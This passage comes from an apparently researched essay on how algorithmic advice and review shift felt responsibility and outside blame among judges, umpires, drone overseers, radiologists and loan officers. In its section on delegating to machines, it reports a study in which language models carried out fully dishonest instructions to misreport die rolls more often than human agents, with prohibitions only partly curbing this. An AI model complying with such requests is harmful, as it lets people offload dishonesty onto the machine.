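One explanation is that the recommendation did carry information. As Albright acknowledges, the risk levels only rank defendants, so a judge who hears "moderate" doesn't know how many moderate-risk defendants get into trouble. She might take the recommendation to mean that the number is small. This is a poor explanation for the misdemeanour cases, where she hardly needed reassurance, but it could account for part of the effect at the cut-off.

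Judges may also have thought they should follow the legislature, whether or not anyone would blame them for doing otherwise. Or they may have followed the recommendation because it was easier, although departing from it took little more effort than saying "flight risk" over the phone.

Different evidence would help separate these explanations. If liability is the reason, the effect should be larger for judges facing an election soon, and for charges that would make the news if the defendant offended again. It should shrink if the recommendation is confidential, because a judge can't point to advice that the public doesn't know about. If judges are avoiding effort, the effect should shrink when they no longer have to give a reason. Publishing the misconduct rate for each risk level beforehand would rule out the information theory as the explanation for any remaining effect, because the recommendation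 would then add nothing about risk.

Albright's anecdotes suggest that people think about blame. After a man released on low bail by a Milwaukee court killed people, critics of the district attorney complained that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about ignoring an algorithm's high-risk warning, said "and you're just going to let them go?" Albright also cites New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. That is weaker evidence, because a judge who receives advice still has a choice.

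Other research supports the claim that recommendations affect decisions, but doesn't show why. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when arithmetic mistakes in sentencing worksheets made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the mistakes affected the sentence the judge imposed. Judges could have responded this way because they wanted protection from blame or because they thought the recommended sentence was right.

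### Was the extra leniency a mistake?

In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model, the effect of the penalty is a distortion because the person starts out with the same aims as the organisation. Kentucky's judges may have started out with different aims. A judge who is blamed for every crime by a released defendant, but never for a needless detention, is likely to be too harsh even without software. As Albright points out, a recommendation that takes away some of that blame could bring her decisions closer to what the public wants.

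The legislature wanted judges to be lenient more often than they had been. It recommended leniency for scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched the existing rate. The choice of 14 was a policy decision, and Albright can't show whether it was a good one because the study measures what judges decided, not how the defendants then behaved.

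In Kentucky, judges were lenient with high-risk defendants near the cut-off about as often after the law as before it. This is some evidence that judges did not take the lack of a recommendation for these defendants as a hint to be harsh.

### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

A machine that checks a decision afterwards changes the consequences of a mistake in a different way. Professional tennis introduced such a check in 2006, when some tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking camera system, shows the crowd whether the ball was in or out, and its result replaces the umpire's call.

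David Almog, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Daniel Martin studied the effect in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024). They compared umpires' calls at top tournaments with Hawk-Eye's records of where the balls landed. Hawk-Eye was already tracking balls before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could also count umpires' mistakes from the period without review.

Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. They also called more balls in, so they wrongly called balls out less often, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes were balls wrongly called in.

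The direction makes sense if one mistake is more embarrassing than the other. A wrong "out" stops the rally, and if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has visibly interrupted a point that should have continued. After a wrong "in", play goes on, and a player who wants to challenge has to stop and risk losing the point. Almog and colleagues used the data to fit a model of umpires with limited attention and estimated how much the prospect of being overruled mattered to the umpires. They found that umpires under review gave more weight to avoiding a wrong "out".

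The doctor's formula also applies to an umpire. Suppose he dislikes both mistakes equally, so he calls a ball out if he thinks it's more than 50% likely to be out. If review makes him dislike a wrong "out" twice as much, he needs to be more than 2/3 sure. He would then call a ball "in" even if he thought it was 60% likely to be out.

On its own, that change would produce more mistakes, since an umpire would be making the less likely call on every ball between 50% and 67%. The overall fall in mistakes suggests that umpires were also watching more closely. Better training could have contributed too, and this is hard to rule out because the comparison is between an earlier period and a later one. Whatever the cause, calls became more accurate overall but also biased in a new way.

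### A shield before, exposure after

In Kentucky the judge received advice before deciding and could share the blame with whoever gave it. The umpire received none, and the machine could then show thousands of people that he was wrong. Albright cites the umpire study as related work on the consequences of errors for the decision-maker. But advice can soften those consequences for people who follow it, while review makes them worse for anyone whose error it reveals.

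The penalty and the shield can lead to the same choices, because the doctor's threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of her two possible mistakes. When the machine advises against treatment, a penalty that raises her cost of needless treatment from 1 to 4 moves the threshold from 20% to 50%. A shield that lowers her cost of a missed illness from 4 to 1 has the same effect, because either change makes the two costs equal. Somebody who saw only her decisions couldn't tell whether a penalty or a shield had changed them.

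The penalty and the shield differ in how much reason they give her to find out more. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 50% and could settle the question by spending an hour with the old records, and that hour is worth 1 to her. Under the penalty, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the hour is worth spending. Under the shield, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the hour is worth, so she doesn't check. This fits the umpires, who seem to have paid more attention when mistakes had worse consequences. The court data don't record what Kentucky's judges discussed on the telephone, so we don't know whether they asked fewer questions once they had a recommendation to point to.

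Most workplaces combine the two. The loan officer gets a recommendation before he decides, and the monthly sheet comes afterwards. But the sheet exposes him to blame only when he approves a loan against advice, so he is still protected whenever he agrees with the software. If the manager listed all of an officer's bad loans, including those the software recommended, he would lose that protection on approvals and have more reason to read the files marked "approve", though this wouldn't help the groomer, whose file is marked "refuse".

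## Who feels responsible and whom others blame

A recommendation protects the loan officer from blame only if other people accept "the system advised it" as an excuse. It may also lead him to think that the software turned the dog groomer down. Either effect can occur without the other, so an officer can feel innocent and still lose his job, or feel guilty about a refusal for which nobody else blames him.

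### Ten drone flights

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes as a machine narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

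The right action was available on each of the first nine flights, but every action on the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one option felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly. Felt responsibility therefore dropped when only one option was left, rather than shrinking gradually as the AI removed options. People in the one-option group could still reject that option, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues think being able to reject it was probably a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone.

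The participants with one option felt less responsible, but they don't seem to have shifted most of the responsibility they stopped feeling to anyone else. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility did not change significantly. The abstract reports no change for the AI either, but the results section gives a small but significant difference between the groups with one and six options. A rough measure of effect size, the test statistic divided by one less than the number of participants, is about 0.36 for people's own responsibility and 0.04 for the AI's.

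No action would have saved the drone on the tenth flight, yet people with a choice saw a stronger causal link between themselves and the crash than people with only one option did. The questions on this included whether they could have prevented the crash. The correct answer was no in every group, so the people with one option were more accurate.

A menu of options can thus make people feel responsible for harm they could not prevent. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. On this evidence, having two buttons may be enough to make the loan officer feel that the refusal was his decision, even if the monthly sheet means he hardly ever uses one of them.

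Limiting people to one option was also the only restriction that improved their accuracy, so the safest design made them feel least responsible. However, the participants weren't trained overseers, and no real drones were at risk. The phrase "responsible for the crash" is also ambiguous between causal and moral responsibility.

### Measuring the sense of agency in milliseconds

People asked whether they felt in control may give the answer they think is proper. Some psychologists therefore use an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the tendency for a voluntary action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they were.

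In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported that people perceived a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Participants watched a fast-moving clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. Compared with trials that had only a key press or only a tone, they judged the press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the gap seemed longer. Many researchers have since treated a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

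Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) applied the measure to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. Binding weakened as the autopilot did more, and it was related to how much control participants said they had. This suggests that the officer's sense of agency would be weaker if the software already filled in "refuse" and he only had to confirm it. But these experiments concern effects that follow an action almost at once, while the groomer's letter arrives days after the click.

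Researchers also dispute what binding measures. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Marc Buehner (2012) found that binding also occurs when a machine, rather than the participant, causes the effect. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding in people who kept still and watched a virtual hand press a button. If these researchers are right, binding may mostly show that a person sees one event as the cause of another, rather than that they feel they caused it themselves.

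In an experiment by Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025), *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They worked alone, with an aggressive AI, or with a cautious AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. But the implicit measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases, so someone who used only that measure could have concluded that the cadets felt fully in charge.

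Even a strong sense of agency may not lead people to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The drivers generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Drivers who trusted the car more were also less likely to stay aware of the road. These are stated intentions rather than observed driving, but they suggest that a reviewer who feels responsible may still not check.

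### Telling a machine to make money

In the cases so far, a machine limited or advised a person. People can also instruct a machine and let it do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In their main task, participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and they gave it instructions in one of three ways:

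- They wrote explicit rules stating which number to report for each roll.
- They chose the examples from which the machine would learn, and these ranged from honest reports to dishonest ones.
- They set a goal on a dial between accuracy and profit.

About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with roughly three-quarters of those who wrote rules, half of those who chose examples, and fewer than one in six of those who only had to set a goal.

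To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas with the dial they can ask for profit without mentioning a lie. The experiment measured dishonesty, not feelings, so it is a natural inference, but still an inference, that cheating feels less like one's own act when the instruction is vague. Some participants may have turned the dial toward profit without being sure what the machine would do, although that uncertainty also gives them an excuse.

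This matters for the people who set terms for the loan officer. The threshold setter might never write a rule to refuse people who went bankrupt because they were ill, but she could get much the same result by asking for the most profitable set of loans.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents or for language models. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may comply at different rates. Some of the human agents refused. A refusal makes a manager aware of what she has asked for, and she can lose this when she delegates to software.

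### "Kevin made a mistake"

People may pass more responsibility to software when their employer calls it an employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an experiment, led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which more than 1,200 managers reviewed identical work. The researchers described the AI that produced it as either an employee or a tool. When they called it an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors and assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

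That is nearly an even exchange, unlike in the drone experiment, where the AI's rating barely changed. The managers were also 44% more likely to send the work to someone else for further review, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. One participant described colleagues who blamed an AI system named Kevin whenever errors appeared. The system can't explain its errors or be fired for them, so shifting accountability to it didn't help anyone with a complaint.

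Those figures may overstate the effect. The magazine SUCCESS (2026) reports that only 813 of the 1,261 managers gave responses that the researchers considered reliable, and that the differences across the full sample were small.

By contrast, Gaetano (2026) reports in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* that people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human, even when judging themselves. Both findings could be right. If people regard software as a tool, they can hold only the human responsible, but if it is called an "employee", they can also assign responsibility to the software. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

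### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

How responsible the officer feels will matter little to a court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) describes an early experiment on how outsiders judge a person who uses AI advice. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the patient always came to harm.

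When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the risk. This surprised lawyers who had expected juries to punish any doctor who departed from standard care on an AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law might encourage doctors to use AI.

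Radiology is a harder test because a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, so the doctor has no standard answer to fall back on. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors and decide whether a radiologist was liable. Of these participants, 652 judged a case about a missed brain bleed and 682 judged a case about a missed abnormality in the chest.

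Each case had five versions. One did not mention AI. The AI had also missed the abnormality in two versions and had found it in the other two. One version of each pair gave an error rate for the AI.

In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The pattern was similar but weaker in the chest case.

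These results are stronger evidence that radiologists are blamed more when they disagree with a correct AI than that they are blamed less when they agree with a wrong one. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people. A fall from 56% to 50% could then easily be due to chance, but a rise to nearly 75% would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The extra blame may be rational. The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but when the AI raised an alarm, he had a reason to look again and so was, in the philosophers' terms, in a better position to know. The strength of that reason depends on how often such alarms are false.

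Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 30 show a bleed. It flags 56 scans, 28 of them correctly, and clears the other 944, missing two bleeds. Half of its alarms are wrong (its false discovery rate), but only about 0.2% of its all-clears are wrong (its false omission rate). A perfect radiologist would overrule this AI on half its alarms. A jury hears only about the patient for whom overruling the AI was a mistake, and may picture a doctor who ignored a machine that is nearly always right.

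Participants who learned about error rates were more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if participants knew the false omission rate, which is how often the AI is wrong when it clears a scan. Participants were also more lenient toward a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew how often its alarms were false. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise think of AI as magic, which fits the second result better than the first. If an AI is seldom wrong when it clears a scan, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, so participants may have excused the radiologist because they thought highly of the AI.

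### Does it help to read the scan twice?

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), the same team then asked whether the radiologist's way of working affects his liability. In the case that all 282 participants read, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it.

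After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were "almost 50%" more likely to side against him after one reading. By the study's own counts, they were 41% more likely to do so, which is still a large difference given that the second reading did not help the patient.

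The 53% is also close to the 56% in the earlier experiment, which used the same case without AI. Reading first may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, though comparisons between separate groups of participants are rough.

It is unclear which part of the second version made the difference. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for taking more care, even though he missed the bleed twice. Or they may have cared that he formed his own opinion before he saw the AI's. A third version, in which he read the scan twice but only after seeing the AI's result, would help separate these explanations. The distinction matters to a hospital because an extra reading takes time. Bernstein told the journal AJMC (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that each practice must decide for itself how to balance reading time against liability.

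Hospitals might adopt double reading because it looks good in court, even though nothing in these experiments shows that it would catch more bleeds. Penn State also quotes Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird, who says that radiologists who are afraid to disagree with an AI will send patients for unnecessary follow-up scans, which will cost the patients money and cause them worry.

To read first, the loan officer would have to open the groomer's file before "refuse" appears on his screen. He has four minutes per file, so he would have to do both readings in the time he now has for one.

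### Whom do workers and managers blame?

At first glance, workplace surveys are more reassuring for front-line staff. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey by TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, of 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, logistics and similar trades. Each worker read about a faulty safety procedure and was randomly told that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

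When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. This seems to contradict the idea of a moral crumple zone.

In the other two versions, the combined share for leadership and the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when an AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it. If the three groups were about the same size, the seven-point gap between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could be chance, but the 17-point gap between the two AI drafts probably isn't. Adding a reviewer reduced the blame placed on leadership and the safety department. Some of that blame may have shifted to the reviewer, as critics of oversight rules would predict.

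Workers and leaders also disagreed about whether anyone was reviewing. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents at their firm, compared with 36% of front-line workers and 23% of safety professionals, who presumably know most about it. A leader who believes that a review took place is likely to blame whoever he thinks carried it out.

TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in safety, and its scenario concerns a document that many people use rather than a decision about one case. It also surveyed workers, who may not like blaming other workers. A survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, published in *The Adaptive Advantage* (October 2026) by Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective, gave a different result. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter thought the employee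 who used an AI agent should answer for its serious mistake. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about as many didn't know.

Roughly 25% of these leaders would hold the employee to account, against 9% of the workers. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison. One was about an injury caused by a document nobody had checked, and the other was about an unspecified mistake by an agent that somebody was using. "Answering for" a mistake is also milder than being to blame for it. But the higher figure is among the leaders, which should worry a loan officer, since managers rather than colleagues decide who keeps a job.

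Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the report, said that when he asked senior executives who was accountable, the most common reply was that they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The same article reports that 83% of the managers surveyed had a person approve the AI's work or make the final decision, though their firms may not have settled what that person would answer for.

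Senior staff complain of the same mismatch between control and accountability. People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems* reports that, in an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 67% of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. CIO Dive reports that, in a survey by the communications firm 8x8, more than half of technology leaders said their firm held the chief information officer responsible for AI errors. These results may be biased, because both companies sell technology to such executives and the executives were describing their own burdens. Unlike the loan officer, a chief information officer can usually commission an audit or cancel a contract.

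### Where the feeling and the blame part

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility probably differs most from the blame others assign when the reviewer can select an action but has no practical alternative, like the drone participants with one option. An outsider who saw only the log would know that a person selected an action and the drone crashed. If the outsider blamed whoever made the final click, the reviewer would not understand why she was being blamed.

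Conversely, someone with several options may feel guilty about harm she couldn't have prevented. This would be convenient for an employer, because a reviewer who already believes a bad outcome was her fault is less likely to ask who set her workload or chose the options on her screen.

Delegation produces a third kind of mismatch. The participants who turned the dial toward profit could tell themselves that they had never asked for a lie, but an observer who could see the dial would probably be less forgiving. In the bank, the groomer sees the officer's name but not the threshold, so the person who set it may avoid both guilt and the groomer's anger.

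Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The mock jurors couldn't assign any to a manufacturer because the radiologist was the only defendant in their case. Some might have put most of the blame on a vendor or a hospital if given that option.

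A weakness of comparing felt responsibility with blame is that the two have been studied in different situations. The research on felt responsibility uses drones, clocks and dice, while the research on blame uses injured patients and faulty safety procedures. To measure the gap between how responsible people feel and how much others blame them, researchers would have to let people make decisions with an AI, ask how responsible they felt, and then show the same decisions to observers who could blame anyone involved.

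### From a vignette to a verdict

The mock-jury percentages are poor predictions of how often doctors will lose in court. Patients won about 23% of medical malpractice trials in American state courts in 2005, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, while at least half of the mock jurors sided with the patient in most versions of the brain-bleed case. Real trials include lawyers and expert witnesses, and the parties tend to settle the clearest cases before trial. The short story also presented the bleed on the scan as a fact. In a real case, the two sides may argue over whether a competent radiologist would have seen it and whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient.

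The differences between versions are more useful, because random assignment means that the AI's role caused them. They might shrink in court, where a defence lawyer can call an expert to explain false alarms. But they could also grow, because jurors deliberate and vote as a group. In *The American Jury* (1966), a study of criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually won. Suppose that twelve jurors are drawn independently from people like those in the double-reading experiment. If 53% of such people side with the patient, the probability that at least seven of the twelve start on the patient's side is about 47%. If 75% do, it is about 95%. A difference of 22 percentage points between individuals could therefore become nearly 50 points between juries.

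According to Penn State, most claims settle out of court and out of the public record, which is one reason the researchers used invented cases. Because lawyers and insurers settle according to what they expect a jury to do, these experiments may affect settlements before any court has confirmed the findings. A hospital's lawyer who has read the findings might well advise against overruling the AI.

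Regulators work differently, because they can choose whom to pursue. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records and failed to review them. The agency held the company at fault in the letter, which SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes. This fits the TRADESAFE workers' view of an unreviewed draft. It is one case, however, and the company had no reviewer whom the agency or anyone else could have blamed.

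Employers' judgements are even harder to predict from vignettes. A participant who reads about a missed bleed judges one decision with a known bad outcome, whereas a manager sees a year of decisions, mostly without learning how they turned out. The manager may also dismiss someone for being slow or for missing a target, as naviHealth did with Amber Lynch. The loan officer could make a decision that any jury would excuse and still score badly on the monthly sheet.

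The double-reading result also depends on participants accepting that the radiologist had read the scan on his own before he saw the AI's answer. The researchers told them so, but in a real dispute he would have to prove it. If the hospital's system had stored only his final report, he would have no way to show what he had thought first.

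## Recording and measuring individual judgement

Like the radiologist, the loan officer would need a record made at the time to prove what he thought of the dog groomer's file, and the bank's log doesn't contain one. The bank could also record his signature, his written reasons for overrides, his decision before he saw the recommendation, or his results on test files with known answers.

### Signatures and written reasons

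A signature proves that somebody using the officer's login accepted the decision. Signing takes almost no effort, and the groomer can see whom to ask for an explanation. But the officer can sign 31 files in a row without reading any of them. Signing probably won't make him read more, because in *Check the Box!* reminding people of their responsibility didn't make them check more. A signature also records who had the duty to decide, but the officer may never have to explain the decision.

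Written reasons can provide more evidence of the officer's judgement. If he approves the loan and writes "bankruptcy caused by hospital bill, four years of payments on time", his manager can check the bill, and an auditor can later find out whether similar applicants repaid. But writing this might take three of the four minutes he has for the file, and he can avoid the work by pasting in a stock phrase, much as Kentucky's judges could say "flight risk". The record also contains nothing about the many files on which he agreed with the software.

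Having to give reasons can change people's decisions. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial in 47 American practices. Some doctors had to type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed antibiotics for an illness that antibiotics don't help. Their rate of such prescriptions fell from 23% to 5% over 18 months, while the control group's rate fell from 24% to 13%.

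Those doctors were departing from guidelines that were nearly always right. At the loan desk, the same requirement would discourage good overrides along with bad ones. The bank could make the requirement fairer by also asking officers for a sentence of explanation on a few randomly chosen files where they agreed with the software.

### Judgements entered first

The bank could instead hide the recommendation until the officer has entered "approve" or "refuse". Of the four records, only this one can show how he judged the groomer's file without the software. Suppose two officers each end up agreeing with the software on 95% of files, but before seeing its recommendations, one had chosen the same answer on 94% of files and the other on only 70%. They would look the same in the bank's present log, though the second officer relied on the software much more. He may have been right to, since the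 record doesn't show whether his initial answers were better than the software's.

Officers can be asked to record their own answer before they see the software's recommendation. An officer in a hurry can enter "refuse" every time and then copy the recommendation. Time stamps would expose a first answer that took him six seconds, but not a guess at what the software was likely to recommend. To give an honest first answer, he has to read the file properly, which he seldom has time to do. Asking for a first answer on only three random files a day would take less time, but he would know which files they were and could be more careful with them than with the rest.

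There is some evidence that it matters whether people give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Overall, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received a recommendation with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The participants were choosing ingredients for healthier meals, so a bank would have to test the idea on its own staff. A record of the first answer might also protect the officer, since mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

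### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can also add unmarked test cases to a reviewer's work, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. Unlike an agreement rate, her results show how often she catches mistakes, but they don't show how she handled any particular real case.

The company would need many test cases to measure how often the insurance reviewer who handles 200 claims a day catches wrong recommendations. If it planted 20 wrong recommendations and she caught eight, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If it planted 200 and she caught 80, the range would narrow to roughly 33–47%. At ten a day, the larger test would last 20 working days and take 20 minutes of her time each day. The company would also have to plant correct recommendations, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting the recommendation on every claim that looked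 like a test.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the invented customers have no history with the company, and may then warn their colleagues. In lending, the bank may not know the right answer, since an old loan that ended in default may still have been a good risk when the bank made it.

Airport security has used planted cases for years. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. One reason is that people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planted cases might therefore keep reviewers alert. They would also make the reviewer look better than she is, because ten planted mistakes a day would double the number of wrong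 recommendations she normally sees.

### A number for the reviewer's contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to measure a person's causal responsibility, as distinct from blame, for decisions made with a machine. They measure how much of the uncertainty about the person's action remains once we know what the machine reported.

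Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which says how hard an outcome is to predict, so that a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. If *Z* is the action taken, the full formula is

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*<sub>1</sub>…*Y*<sub>m</sub>, *Y*<sub>a</sub>, *Y*<sub>s</sub>) / H(*Z*).

H(*Z*) is the entropy of the action. The top line is the entropy that remains once we know the machine's measurements (*Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y*<sub>m</sub>), its analysis of them (*Y*<sub>a</sub>) and the action it selected (*Y*<sub>s</sub>). When the machine only gives the person a recommendation *Y*, this shortens to

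H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

The score is 0 if the recommendation always allows us to predict the action, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

Suppose the bank's software recommends "approve" on half the files and "refuse" on the other half, and the officer follows each kind of recommendation 95% of the time. He then approves half of all applicants, so H(*Z*) is one bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation is

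−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits,

which gives him a score of about 0.29. If he followed 80% of the recommendations, he would score about 0.72. The score therefore isn't the share of files he overrides, and it rises steeply with the first few overrides.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon system with a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and makes the final decision on every attack. Once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her score fell below 20%. The score was the same whether she had to authorise each attack or could only veto it, although the model ignores time pressure. She relied on the machine less, and so scored higher, if its designers weighed missed targets against false alarms very differently from the way she did. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human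 in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

### How to score well by rolling a die

Any departure from the recommendations can raise the score, whether or not it improves the decision. Suppose an officer reads nothing and rolls a twenty-sided die for each file. If he reverses the software's recommendation on a 1 and follows it otherwise, he scores 0.29, the same as before. If he ignored the software and tossed a coin for each file, he would score 1. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because his decisions would be perfectly predictable from the recommendations. One who refused everybody would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

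A careful reviewer can score low. Suppose an officer covers the recommendation, reads each file and decides for himself. If he agrees with the software 95% of the time, he also scores about 0.29, even though he would have made every decision the same way without it. The model measures only the person's unique contribution, so he gets little credit for what the software would also have found. His first answers would distinguish him from the officer with the die. If the bank paid bonuses for high scores, officers would have a financial incentive to override at random.

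The score is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that neither the person nor the machine changes much in the meantime. That assumption fails when someone is learning the job or getting tired. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to a simple automated system with one type of failure, notes another problem: organisations often have too few people in a given role to survey them systematically.

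The groomer wants to know about one decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the average score can't be calculated from a single event, and they propose two other measures for such cases.

One measure of a loan officer's contribution looks at the information behind the decision. It compares the probability of default that a rational officer would reach using everything he had with the probabilities he would have reached from the software alone and from the file alone. The score is 0 if the software alone would have led him to the same probability, and 1 if the file alone would have. If the software and the file point to the same probability, the score is 0.5, so a careful officer who agrees with the software gets half the credit. Investigators usually know only what the officer did, so they would have to reconstruct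 the probabilities. Recording his judgement before he sees the software's output would help, because it shows which way he leaned on the file alone.

The other measure asks how reasonable the action was. If *U* is the expected benefit of an action, given what the person knew, the score is

*e*<sup>*U*(chosen action) − *U*(best action)</sup>,

so the best action scores 1. Suppose, as before, that the officer puts the groomer's risk at 11%, which makes approving the loan worth $250 more to the bank than refusing it. If the bank counts in thousands of dollars, refusing her scores *e*<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 0.78, which looks fairly reasonable. If it counts in dollars, the same refusal scores practically zero. Somebody would have to fix the scale before looking at the case, or an investigator could make almost any mistake look reasonable or absurd.

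Douer and Meyer give the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its systems. Its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, because many warning systems produce frequent false alarms, and ignoring a warning may be sensible given what people know at the time.

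### Do people know how much they contribute?

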